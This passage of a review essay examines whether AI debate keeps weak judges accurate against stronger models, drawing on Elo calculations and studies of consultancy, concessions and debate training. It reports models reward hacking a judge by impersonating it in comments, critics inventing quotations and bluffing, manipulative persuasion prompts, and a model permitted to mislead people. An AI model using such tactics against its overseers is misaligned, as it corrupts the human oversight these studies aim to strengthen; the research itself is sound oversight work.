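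For two real models, the proofs imply that strengthening the dishonest model should not raise the false side's win rate once the weaker, honest model can do everything its role requires and the judge is reliable on single steps. The Elo formula with a fixed truth advantage instead implies that this rate keeps rising as the gap in strength grows. Researchers could compare the two predictions by keeping the honest model fixed and giving it increasingly strong opponents, once with free-form transcripts and once with a protocol in which the judge rules on a single step.

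The proofs do not establish how often real models meet their conditions, and even rare mistakes can lose many debates. If an honest prover in doubly-efficient debate gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will write a flawless 100-step argument only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). An opponent that finds any mistake can win the rest. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the share of flawless arguments rises to about 90%. A weaker model is likely to make more mistakes, and a stronger opponent is likely to find more of them.

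## Whether a fixed judge is misled more often as the gap widens

The four views predict different results for an experiment in which researchers keep the same judge, use increasingly capable debaters, and count how often the judge picks the false answer. Optimists expect that count to fall, and pessimists expect it to rise. Published studies have found both, largely because researchers have raised capability in two different ways. Some strengthen both debaters, while others strengthen a single adviser who has no opponent. Neither method tests a strong debater against a weak one, so the effect of that mismatch on the judge can only be inferred for now.

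### When both debaters improve together

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat debate as one of four games between a capable AI system and a weaker overseer. They took 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PrOntoQA (formal logic) and QuALITY. Thirteen models served as both judges and debaters, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to an early-2025 version of GPT-4o. The debaters took turns for three rounds, and the judge did not see the source text.

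Each result pairs one judge with one debating model, which evidently argues both sides. The judge wins if it picks the correct answer, and otherwise the debating model wins. Every model gets two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. The difference between a judge's rating and a debater's gives the judge's chance of being right.

A debater's rating here measures how often a judge goes wrong after hearing two copies of that model argue, whereas in Khan and colleagues' tournament it measured how well the model did against other debaters. Engels and colleagues plotted debater and judge ratings against general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

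Judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the datasets, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. On BoolQ, both were mostly flat. A given judge was therefore wrong about as often with two weak debaters as with two strong ones.

Engels and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that better debaters can make judges more accurate, but their result is weaker than those findings. If stronger pairs of debaters made a fixed judge more accurate, as they did in the tournament study, debaters' ratings on this scale would fall as general ability rose. With only 20 questions per dataset, though, the experiment could easily miss a shallow slope in either direction.

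The line should be flat if the two debaters' gains cancel out. In the Elo model, self-play accuracy depends only on the truth advantage, so it stays the same when both sides improve equally. It would fall if only the debater on the false side improved, but the experiment included no such debates.

The flat line is also bad news for a weak truth-teller because it suggests that the truth advantage does not grow with skill. In the break-even model, only growth in that advantage could offset a stronger opponent's lead.

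Apart from cancellation, another possible explanation is that the more capable models were no better at the task. This may be what happened in Wargames, another of the four games, in which one model role-plays trying to escape from a company's computers while another tries to contain it. The escaping model's rating was mostly flat too, even though it faces no equal whose gains could cancel its own. The same could be true of the debaters, since no model debated a different one. Cancellation still seems more likely for debate, because stronger models usually beat weaker ones in the tournament.

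Engels and colleagues go too far when they call the debate result promising and suggest that a specialised overseer might remain effective against extremely persuasive systems. Every persuasive debater in the experiment faced an equally persuasive opponent, and most of the judge's protection may have come from that opponent. They acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other, which would remove the protection even in self-play.

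### How Engels and colleagues arrive at 51.7%

The best-known result from this work is that oversight through debate has a 51.7% chance of success when the overseen system is 400 points more capable than its overseer. At the same gap, the chance is 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for Wargames. In debate, the 400 points are the gap between the judge and the debaters, who are equal in strength to each other.

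The 51.7% is a calculation based on fitted lines. It assumes that people would use a trusted model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then trust that stronger model to oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit straight lines to the judge and debater ratings, so that any level of general ability gives a rating for each role.
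2. Divide the 400 points into n equal steps. With two steps, a judge oversees debaters 200 points above it, and a model at their level then judges debaters another 200 points higher.
3. Use the Elo formula to find the judge's chance of being right at each step, and multiply these chances together, because a single failure breaks the chain.
4. Repeat this for every n from 1 to 20 and keep the highest result.

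Suppose that one step of 400 points gave a 52% chance of success, while two steps of 200 points gave 60% and 80%. The two-step chain would succeed 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), so the single step would be the better choice by this calculation.

The result for debate is weak evidence, partly because nobody ran a debate across a 400-point gap. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the figure depends on extending the lines beyond the data.

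The size of the gap also hardly affects the answer. If the debaters' line were perfectly flat, the first judge would face equally difficult debaters however many steps the chain had. Extra steps would only add chances to fail, so a single step would always be best, and its success rate would be the same for a gap of 40 points or 4,000. The fitted line was close to flat, so the 51.7% mostly reflects how accurate the starting judge was.

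That judge did barely better than chance. Engels and colleagues note that choosing a side at random succeeds 50% of the time in debate, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The difference between 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for checking code for backdoors is therefore not evidence that debate is five times safer.

### When the adviser has no opponent

In consultancy, only one model argues to the judge, so no opponent can counter a gain in its skill. Khan and colleagues tested consultancy on the same QuALITY questions as their debates and strengthened the consultants in the same ways. When the consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. When two such models debated, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

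The accuracy formula for mismatched debates, (t + 1 − f) / 2, also applies here if t is the share of truthful consultants the judge believes and f is the share of lying consultants it believes. The model judge's accuracy of 54% means that it believed truthful consultants only eight percentage points more often than lying ones. For human judges, the difference was 56 points.

Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues sampled more candidate arguments, lying consultants gained more persuasiveness than truthful ones. They suspect that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. Across a larger set of consultants, including some that revised their work after criticism, higher win rates were also associated with lower judge accuracy.

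Some of that decline follows from arithmetic. If a consultant convinced the judge every time, accuracy would be exactly 50%, and Khan and colleagues included that point when fitting their trend line. At lower win rates, however, accuracy did not have to fall. It would have risen if truthful consultants had gained more than lying ones.

The most useful comparison uses only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N sampling. As the models became more persuasive, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became more accurate when two copies of a model debated, but less accurate when a single copy, called a consultant, advised it. The judge and the way the models were strengthened were the same in both cases, so the presence of an opponent is the obvious explanation for the difference. However, consultants could also use 300 words per speech, while debaters had 150.

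The human judges' mistakes suggest how having an opponent helped them. The judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a lying consultant. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the story contained none or the consultant was hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passages that the liar avoids.

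More capable judge models were clearly more accurate in debates but only slightly more accurate in consultancies. Taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo judgements raised accuracy by four points in debates and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. Voting reduces random errors, so the errors in consultancies were probably systematic. More rounds of questions helped judges in consultancies, because lying consultants became less persuasive as the exchange went on.

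Still, judges scored higher on average with even the strongest consultant than without help. Without help, human judges scored 60% and model judges 48%. Advice can therefore raise a judge's overall score while sharply lowering it on the questions where the adviser is wrong.

The overall average also depends on how often the adviser defends a false answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people advised by a single model that chose which answer to support. A more capable adviser would presumably choose correctly more often, so people's accuracy could rise even as its false arguments became harder to resist. The false-side win rate therefore better measures whether a judge is being misled.

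### Strong and weak advisers before two judges

That rate can be worked out for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. The researchers divided their 448 consultancy sessions according to whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with it beforehand. Combining those groups gives the following results:

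| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who held that answer before | Judges who held it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant moved people towards its answer by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. It argued against a correct answer in 140 sessions and talked judges out of that answer in 71 of them. When two copies of GPT-4o debated instead, the side arguing for the wrong answer won only 30% of the time.

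The researchers also compared stronger and weaker consultants before two model judges, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Both judges did better when a consultant argued for the truth and much worse when it argued for a falsehood. GPT-4o, the more capable judge, did better with the stronger consultant and worse with the weaker one. Both consultants swayed Qwen-2.5-7B about equally.

GPT-4o's result does not fit the pattern on QuALITY, where stronger consultants made judges less accurate. This might be because the QuALITY judge had no information about the story and had to rely on the consultant, whereas GPT-4o already had considerable information about COVID-19 and may have been able to recognise a well-supported argument. If so, stronger consultants reduce accuracy most when the judge cannot check their claims.

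Strong and weak consultants may have influenced Qwen equally because even the weak one was already persuasive enough. Qwen's accuracy with a GPT-4o consultant was about 52%, 19 points below its accuracy in debates. A judge that always believed its consultant would score 50%, so Qwen's accuracy could hardly have fallen further. Its result therefore does not show that it would be safe with a stronger consultant.

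Carro and colleagues found that a lone adviser can also mislead a capable judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it consulted Claude Opus 4.5. It fell almost as far when two copies of Opus debated, so adding an equal opponent gave Sonnet little protection overall. But when the instructions gave Sonnet a true general belief about the topic, consulting Opus alone reduced its accuracy from 92% to 75%, while debate raised it slightly.

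### What a weak opponent would add

These results suggest that the judge's error rate in a mismatched debate should fall between the rates for self-play debate and consultancy, though no experiment has tested this inference directly. If the weaker debater is nearly as good as the stronger one, it can find most of the evidence its opponent leaves out, and the debate should go much like self-play. If it can find none of that evidence, the judge is left with one useful speaker, as in consultancy. The judge's error rate should therefore move closer to the consultancy rate as the weaker debater gets worse.

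The COVID-19 study shows how large the effect might be. The top and bottom rows below come from its human judges, and the middle row is the inferred range.

| GPT-4o's opponent | GPT-4o's win rate on the true side | GPT-4o's win rate on the false side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 63% |
| A weaker model (inferred) | 70–84% | 30–63% |
| Another copy of GPT-4o | 70% | 30% |

On this reasoning, replacing the second copy of GPT-4o with weaker and weaker models could double the rate at which the false side wins. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because some of the difference between the top and bottom rows may come from better judges in the debates. The researchers chose the debate judges from people who had already judged consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

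Two other results fit the inference. In Khan and colleagues' most lopsided match, the judge's accuracy was at most 63.5%, well below the 76% it reached when both debaters were strong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a test in which researchers weakened the judge and varied how much opposition it heard during training. The judge's verdicts were least reliable with one speaker, more reliable when a second speaker replied, and most reliable when the first could respond. The test varied the number of speeches and kept the speakers equally able, but it suggests that the benefit grows with the amount of opposition.

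The inference matters only where debate and consultancy give different results, and sometimes the difference is small. For Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief, the judge was about equally accurate under both. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy on programming problems shrank from 14 points to about three with a stronger judge. Such a judge would lose little accuracy if one debater were weak, because debate between strong opponents had helped it so little.

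Consultancy may also be the wrong lower limit, because a weak opponent could mislead the judge more than having no opponent. A judge who hears one adviser knows that the other side is missing and can ask about it, but a judge who hears two debaters may assume that both answers were defended fairly and take a weak case for the correct answer as a sign that it is wrong. Opponents that invent quotations, as the weakest debaters on QuALITY did, might have this effect.

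The error could also be in the opposite direction. If lies are as easy to refute as the 2018 proposal conjectured, even a fairly weak opponent would protect the judge almost as well as a strong one. The false side's win rate would stay near 30% as the gap widened, and rise only when the opponent became too weak to find any flaws in the false argument.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the judge, the questions and the strong debater the same. The strong debater would always argue for the false answer, against truthful opponents ranging from its equal to a very weak model. An opponent with no ability could be simulated with the stock reply that Khan and colleagues used when scoring candidate arguments, which just insists that the speaker is right. Another set of runs would have no opponent.

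*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) uses a related design. One model gives a plain, factual explanation of the correct answer and must not use persuasive techniques. Another defends a falsehood forcefully and may not express any doubt. Both have the same word limit, and a third model picks an answer. The instructions make the contest unequal, so the truthful model may know exactly what is wrong with the false answer and still explain the flaw badly. Using models of different ability would also test whether the truthful model can find the flaw.

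The inference would be wrong if the false side's win rate did not change as the truthful opponent got weaker, even with opponents that could barely follow the question. It would also be wrong if the judge was misled more often with a weak opponent than with none, which would make unequal debates more dangerous than the consultancy results suggest. With about 300 debates against each opponent, an eight-point difference between two opponents would be unlikely to be chance.

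## Whether the truth's advantage comes from models being poor liars

In most experiments, debaters do better when they argue for the correct answer. The truth may be easier to argue because the evidence supports it, or today's models may be bad at defending falsehoods because developers have trained them to be honest. If honesty training is the cause, the advantage could vanish once a debater lies readily. A weak model arguing the true side would then have nothing to offset a stronger opponent's skill.

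Most of the results favour the first explanation when judges can check the evidence, but honesty training may account for much more of the advantage when they can't.

### Debaters that concede

Models assigned the false answer often concede, admitting or hinting that it is wrong. Debater B came close to conceding in the debate about Teena and Eddie, when it dropped its claim about the hike. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded far more often on the false side, even when the prompt told them not to. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people approve of and tends to encourage honesty.

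Concessions make debate look better than it is, because the judge gets an easy win. Suppose that a share c of debates contain a concession, that the judge is always right in those, and that its accuracy in the rest is a. Then

judge accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If the judge were only guessing in the other debates, c would have to be 52% to produce the 76% accuracy that GPT-4-Turbo reached on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues report that rewording part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. They treated that increase as a problem, so the concession rate in the final debates was probably far below half. Half-hearted arguing is harder to count and could still have contributed.

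The tempting false answers in QuALITY helped keep concessions down, because a long story usually contains lines that seem to support such answers. Khan and colleagues also added a message to the prompt in which the debater confirmed the answer it would defend, which noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. Revising drafts after criticism made concessions more common, because a critic could ask the debater defending the false answer for evidence that did not exist. The team therefore let debaters ignore criticism that would weaken their case.

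When Khan and colleagues gave the false side tips on how to deceive, judge accuracy rose instead of falling, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was incorrect. They therefore chose prompts by Elo rating, since concessions lower a debater's rating even though they can raise judge accuracy.

Prompting did not stop debaters from conceding on exam questions and mathematics. A persuasive proof of a wrong answer is hard to write, and debaters often gave up or pointed out the error they had just introduced. Honesty training may not be the only reason, since a debater may also concede because it can find nothing convincing to say. Such a concession reflects a real advantage of arguing for the truth.

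A small follow-up project in 2024 tried to separate the two using abstract algebra questions. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 conceded by default, but concessions almost disappeared when the project split the task into four requests. GPT-4 answered the question, listed mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, described one in detail, and wrote out the faulty solution as a confident student would.

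GPT-4 could evidently write a confident false argument when prompted in the right way, but the project did not test whether those arguments won debates. The method also involves telling the model that the answer is wrong, so it requires an answer key and gives the two sides different instructions.

Newer models may concede less openly. Carro and colleagues worried that two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 would reword their statements until both said much the same thing, so they made each debater argue consistently with a broader position. For example, a debater claiming that US policy in the 1970s focused on exploratory research into supersonic aircraft had to argue from the position that such aircraft had never existed. Human judges still became more accurate, so the truth probably keeps some advantage when the false side cannot back away from its claim. The rule may also have made the false side's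 job harder by tying it to a more extreme claim.

### What the judge can check

Khan and colleagues tested how much evidence matters by running the QuALITY debates in three versions, in which debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. Judge accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone. The pattern was the same in consultancy.

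Free argument helps the debater with the wrong answer because it can fill in what the story lacks. If limited to quotations, that debater can use only lines that happen to suit its answer. When it can also argue in its own words, it can misstate when or why something happened, as Debater B did when it moved a dinner conversation to the hike. The debater with the right answer has less need of this freedom. Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

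Honesty training can't explain these differences, because the same model argued the false side in all three versions. Human judges also seem to have depended on the quotations, since 81% of the 16 who answered a questionnaire during the trials said they mostly used them to decide.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the false answer is correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. They expect useful versions of debate to rely on something checkable, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. A strong model may also know things it cannot cite. They add that all their results come from models that tend to be honest, and that debate may not work with deceptive ones.

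### A persuader with permission to lie

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a model that had much less reason to hold back. They told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to say false things, and explained that participants had agreed to temporary deception. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the model, which had no opponent.

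Participants had answered the last question with little confidence, and GPT-4.5 always argued against their answer. It changed their minds 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, in which participants never learned whether they had been right, also found no truth advantage on the last question.

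The first question was different because participants had been very sure of their answers. Across the two experiments, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The content of the arguments seems to have mattered when participants knew enough to judge it, because the truth had no advantage in a third experiment among participants who received only a one-line hint naming an answer. If people with correct answers were just harder to persuade, the truth would probably have had an advantage there too.

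GPT-4.5 had the same permission to lie on the first question, where the truth had a large advantage, as on the last, where it had none. The questions differed in how much the listener knew, or thought they knew. Taken alone, the last result fits the view that models argue the truth better only because they are reluctant to lie, but the comparison supports the explanation based on evidence. It also means that truth may offer little protection when the judge is unsure and hears only one side.

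### Arguing against a belief

A model assigned the wrong answer may believe it is right, in which case it is not lying when it argues for it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* therefore measured what models believed before they debated. The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

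The four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Each model received one Elo rating for arguing in line with its beliefs and another for arguing against them. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. When the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 on positions it held, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse on positions it rejected. The models were told not to concede, so outright concessions are unlikely to explain the gap.

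The quality ratings suggest that models are not poor liars. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same model about the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. It preferred the arguments against the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and may therefore produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

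The judge's own opinions could explain why the better-rated arguments lost. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, Haiku chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who was arguing. Some of the dilemmas have an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. The four models seem to have agreed on most of them, and Haiku probably did too. If so, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's as well. Swapping sides makes the contest fair between two models, but it doesn't make the unpopular position easier to defend.

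The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models are poor liars. If anything, the quality ratings suggest that they argue competently for positions they reject. When models could choose a side and were given a description of a judge likely to disagree with their belief, they often switched to the judge's side. Without that description, they rarely switched.

### When the stronger debater is sincerely wrong

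If belief does make a debater more persuasive, a strong model that believes a false answer is more dangerous than one that knows it is lying. The Elo model can show how much this might matter. Suppose the truth advantage consists of A points from having better evidence and B points from arguing for what one believes. The stronger model's overall rating is again G points higher. The table sets A, B and G to 100 points each.

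| What the debaters believe | Weaker model's lead on the true side | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe the true answer | A + B − G = 100 | 64% |
| Each believes the answer it defends | A − G = 0 | 50% |
| Both believe the false answer | A − B − G = −100 | 36% |

The QuALITY debates probably resemble the top row most of the time, because both debaters had read the story and could usually work out the answer. People overseeing a strong model would most need help when the model is mistaken, as in the other two rows. Measuring the truth's advantage on questions that both debaters understand could therefore overstate it.

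DeepSeek V3 may often have believed what it was arguing when it beat Mistral 7B in Cao and Zhao's exam debates, because it had picked its own alternative to the official answer.

Nobody has measured well how much a debater gains from believing the answer it defends, and the gain could be small. Jones and colleagues asked participants why GPT-4.5 was so often wrong, after it had misled them on four questions in a row and they had seen the correct answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of honest error at 5.7 and of deliberate deception at 5.9. If judges can't tell a sincere debater from a lying one, belief helps only by improving the arguments, and there is no evidence of that in the quality ratings.

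Another experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing false beliefs, although it tested judges rather than debaters. The researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic, then had them discuss their verdicts in small panels. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 29.3% of the time and a false one 21.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for confidence, and it reversed in panels of different models. Holding a false belief at least did not make these models noticeably easier to persuade.

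### Debaters with no reluctance to lie

Some of the best evidence comes from debaters who never had honesty training. The human debaters in the New York University study had every incentive to deceive, yet the judges were right 84% of the time, which is equivalent to a truth advantage of about 290 Elo points. In the 2018 digit game, the players were search algorithms with no bias against deception, and the honest one usually won. Both experiments had evidence that neither side could fake. By contrast, in the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano describe, dishonest human debaters could often hide an error where nobody could find it.

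Best-of-N sampling provides a similar test within a single model. Khan and colleagues found that the judge model's ratings of 16 candidate arguments varied much more on the false side, which suggests that many of the false arguments were poor and that sampling removed the worst. If poor lying were the main source of the truth's advantage, sampling should have reduced that advantage. It did with lone consultants but not in debates, presumably because the opponent also found better evidence. But sampling can select only from the arguments produced by a model that tends not to lie, so a model trained to deceive might do better.

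A more decisive experiment would compare ordinary debaters with equally capable ones trained to argue either side without conceding, for example through reinforcement learning that rewards winning. Each type would debate with and without verified quotations.

| Source of the truth advantage | Willing liars, verified quotations | Willing liars, no quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Models' reluctance to lie | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
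| Evidence the judge can check | Mostly remains | Shrinks sharply |

Researchers could test the effect of sincere error separately by deleting the decisive passage from the stronger debater's copy of the story, so that it might reach the false answer on its own. The weaker debater would keep the full text. In a comparison group, the stronger debater would know the correct answer but be told not to use that passage. If the stronger debater won more often on the false side when it was sincerely mistaken, the difference in win rates would directly estimate how much belief adds to persuasion.

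## Whether training debaters to win favours the true or the false side

Training, unlike best-of-N sampling, changes the model itself, usually by rewarding it when the judge picks its answer. A debater can earn that reward by finding better evidence, which mostly helps on the true side, or by learning which mistakes the judge makes, which mostly helps on the false side.

On reading-comprehension questions, training has mainly taught debaters to use more evidence. In mathematics, where one copy of a model writes solutions and another attacks them, training has improved the solutions but has also taught critics to persuade judges to reject correct answers.

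### First attempts on QuALITY

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters to win, using versions of Claude 2. Two copies of the debater each wrote one statement about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's, and a judge that could not read the story picked an answer. Training reinforced the winning argument and discouraged the losing one, and both effects were stronger when the judge had a clear preference.

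The debaters won more often as training went on, and best-of-N sampling raised their ratings further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and found that the debaters seemed to be learning to pick the best evidence for their answers. But judge accuracy in self-play showed no strong trend as debaters' ratings rose. Radhakrishnan thought the models were probably not capable enough yet.

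Training the judge had a clearer effect. When the judge learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without any arguments and stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had got better at evaluating debates.

Radhakrishnan also paired debaters of different strength, drawn from different stages of training and using different numbers of samples. Judge accuracy was "quite seriously impacted" by the difference in rating between the honest and dishonest debaters. Some of this effect is built in, because ratings are calculated from wins and every win for the dishonest debater is a judge error. The comparison between judges is more informative, because the judge did notably better after training across the range of rating gaps. Training the judge may therefore partly protect a weaker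 honest debater.

### What self-play training taught debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a positive trend. To train Llama 3 8B for two-turn QuALITY debates, they first had it imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it debate itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. They continued the debate from both speeches, recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

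The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. The debaters never learned which answers were correct.

Training raised the model's expected win rate against an average version of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points. This does not really conflict with the 2023 result, because Radhakrishnan used 500 questions and could easily have missed an effect that small.

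Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The accuracies below combine versions from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who has the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
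| A debate | 77% |

The consultants in the third row never saw each other's speeches, so letting the speakers reply to each other seems to add about two points, though part of that may come from the debaters' different training. Judges were just as accurate after one turn, before either side could reply. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from judges hearing a case for both answers, and refutation added little.

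The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start of training. Consultants tended to quote less as training went on, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Win rates with GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters did not mainly learn the quirks of one judge. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, but the consultants' gains carried over much less well between the same two judges.

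The trained debater also won 82.5% of its matches against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The debaters were mismatched, but the figure combines matches where the trained debater argued the true side with matches where it argued the false side, so it doesn't show how often the false side won.

### Selecting prompts for persuasion or for truth

Reedi and colleagues used their prompt-evolution runs to compare rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them for helping the judge find the truth. In the persuasion runs, a prompt's rating depended on winning debates. In the truth runs, two prompts formed a team, and their rating depended on how often the judge reached the correct answer, adjusted for the difficulty of the question.

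After 20 generations, Reedi and colleagues took the 15 highest-rated prompts from each run and subtracted their accuracy on new questions from their accuracy on the training questions. A large positive difference means the prompts worked mainly on the questions used to select them. The persuasion runs had the smaller difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions.

The advantage is weaker than that count suggests. Nine of the 12 combinations used ten questions or fewer, and the largest difference, 13.94 points, came from a run with three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion led by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, while truth led by 1.6 for the middle one. Persuasion prompts often matched or beat truth prompts on new questions, so selecting for persuasion at least did not seem to reduce accuracy much.

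Some of the winning prompts did not rely on evidence. Among the prompts built around deception, "You try to manipulate" was still in the population after 15 generations. Newer prompts instructed the debater to present itself as the leading authority and claim overwhelming expert agreement, which it can do for either answer. The judge had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, which may have made it easier to sway. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

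### Training a solver and a critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, studies the question in competition mathematics. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the solver, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, argues that it is wrong. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

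The researchers compared three conditions:

1. In the one-turn condition, the judge reads only the solution.
2. In the two-turn condition, it also reads a critique.
3. In the three-turn condition, the solver then replies to the critique.

The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In another run, an answer key replaced the judge to show roughly how well the solver could do with perfect feedback.

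The team wanted to detect reward hacking, which here means earning more from the judge by exploiting its errors. They measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects.

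Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.52. If the solver learns to sound convincing, the judge might accept 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall only to 73%, but MCC would fall to 0.25 because the judge accepts nearly everything.

Something like this happened in the one-turn condition, where the solver's reward kept rising while MCC fell, and the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

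With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up after its peak, though that peak was only slightly higher.

| Condition | Peak accuracy of solutions |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 72.6% |
| Solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

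Some of the stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had changed less after the same number of steps. That could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak. However, the statistical test overstates how certain that gain is, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

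Training with this reward also overrode instructions to deceive. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer." After training, it no longer followed the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary solver. Apparently, it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. The researchers call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in training.

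### Why the critic learned to mislead the judge

The critic's record is much worse. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers could be complex. It behaved this way both in runs with instructions to confirm correct solutions and in runs with instructions to attack regardless.

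These critics had limits of 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, their critiques grew much longer and they won on almost all problems. The DeepMind team concludes that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. In the two-turn condition, the critic now relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it put these claims in bold type and capitals. They easily swayed the judge. The invented quotations might have failed if software had checked them, as it does in many QuALITY debates.

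Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, and solutions became nearly as accurate as those from two-turn training with the normal judge. But the solver also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct in its replies, so the better verdicts did not come from more honest debating. With the normal judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in early tests.

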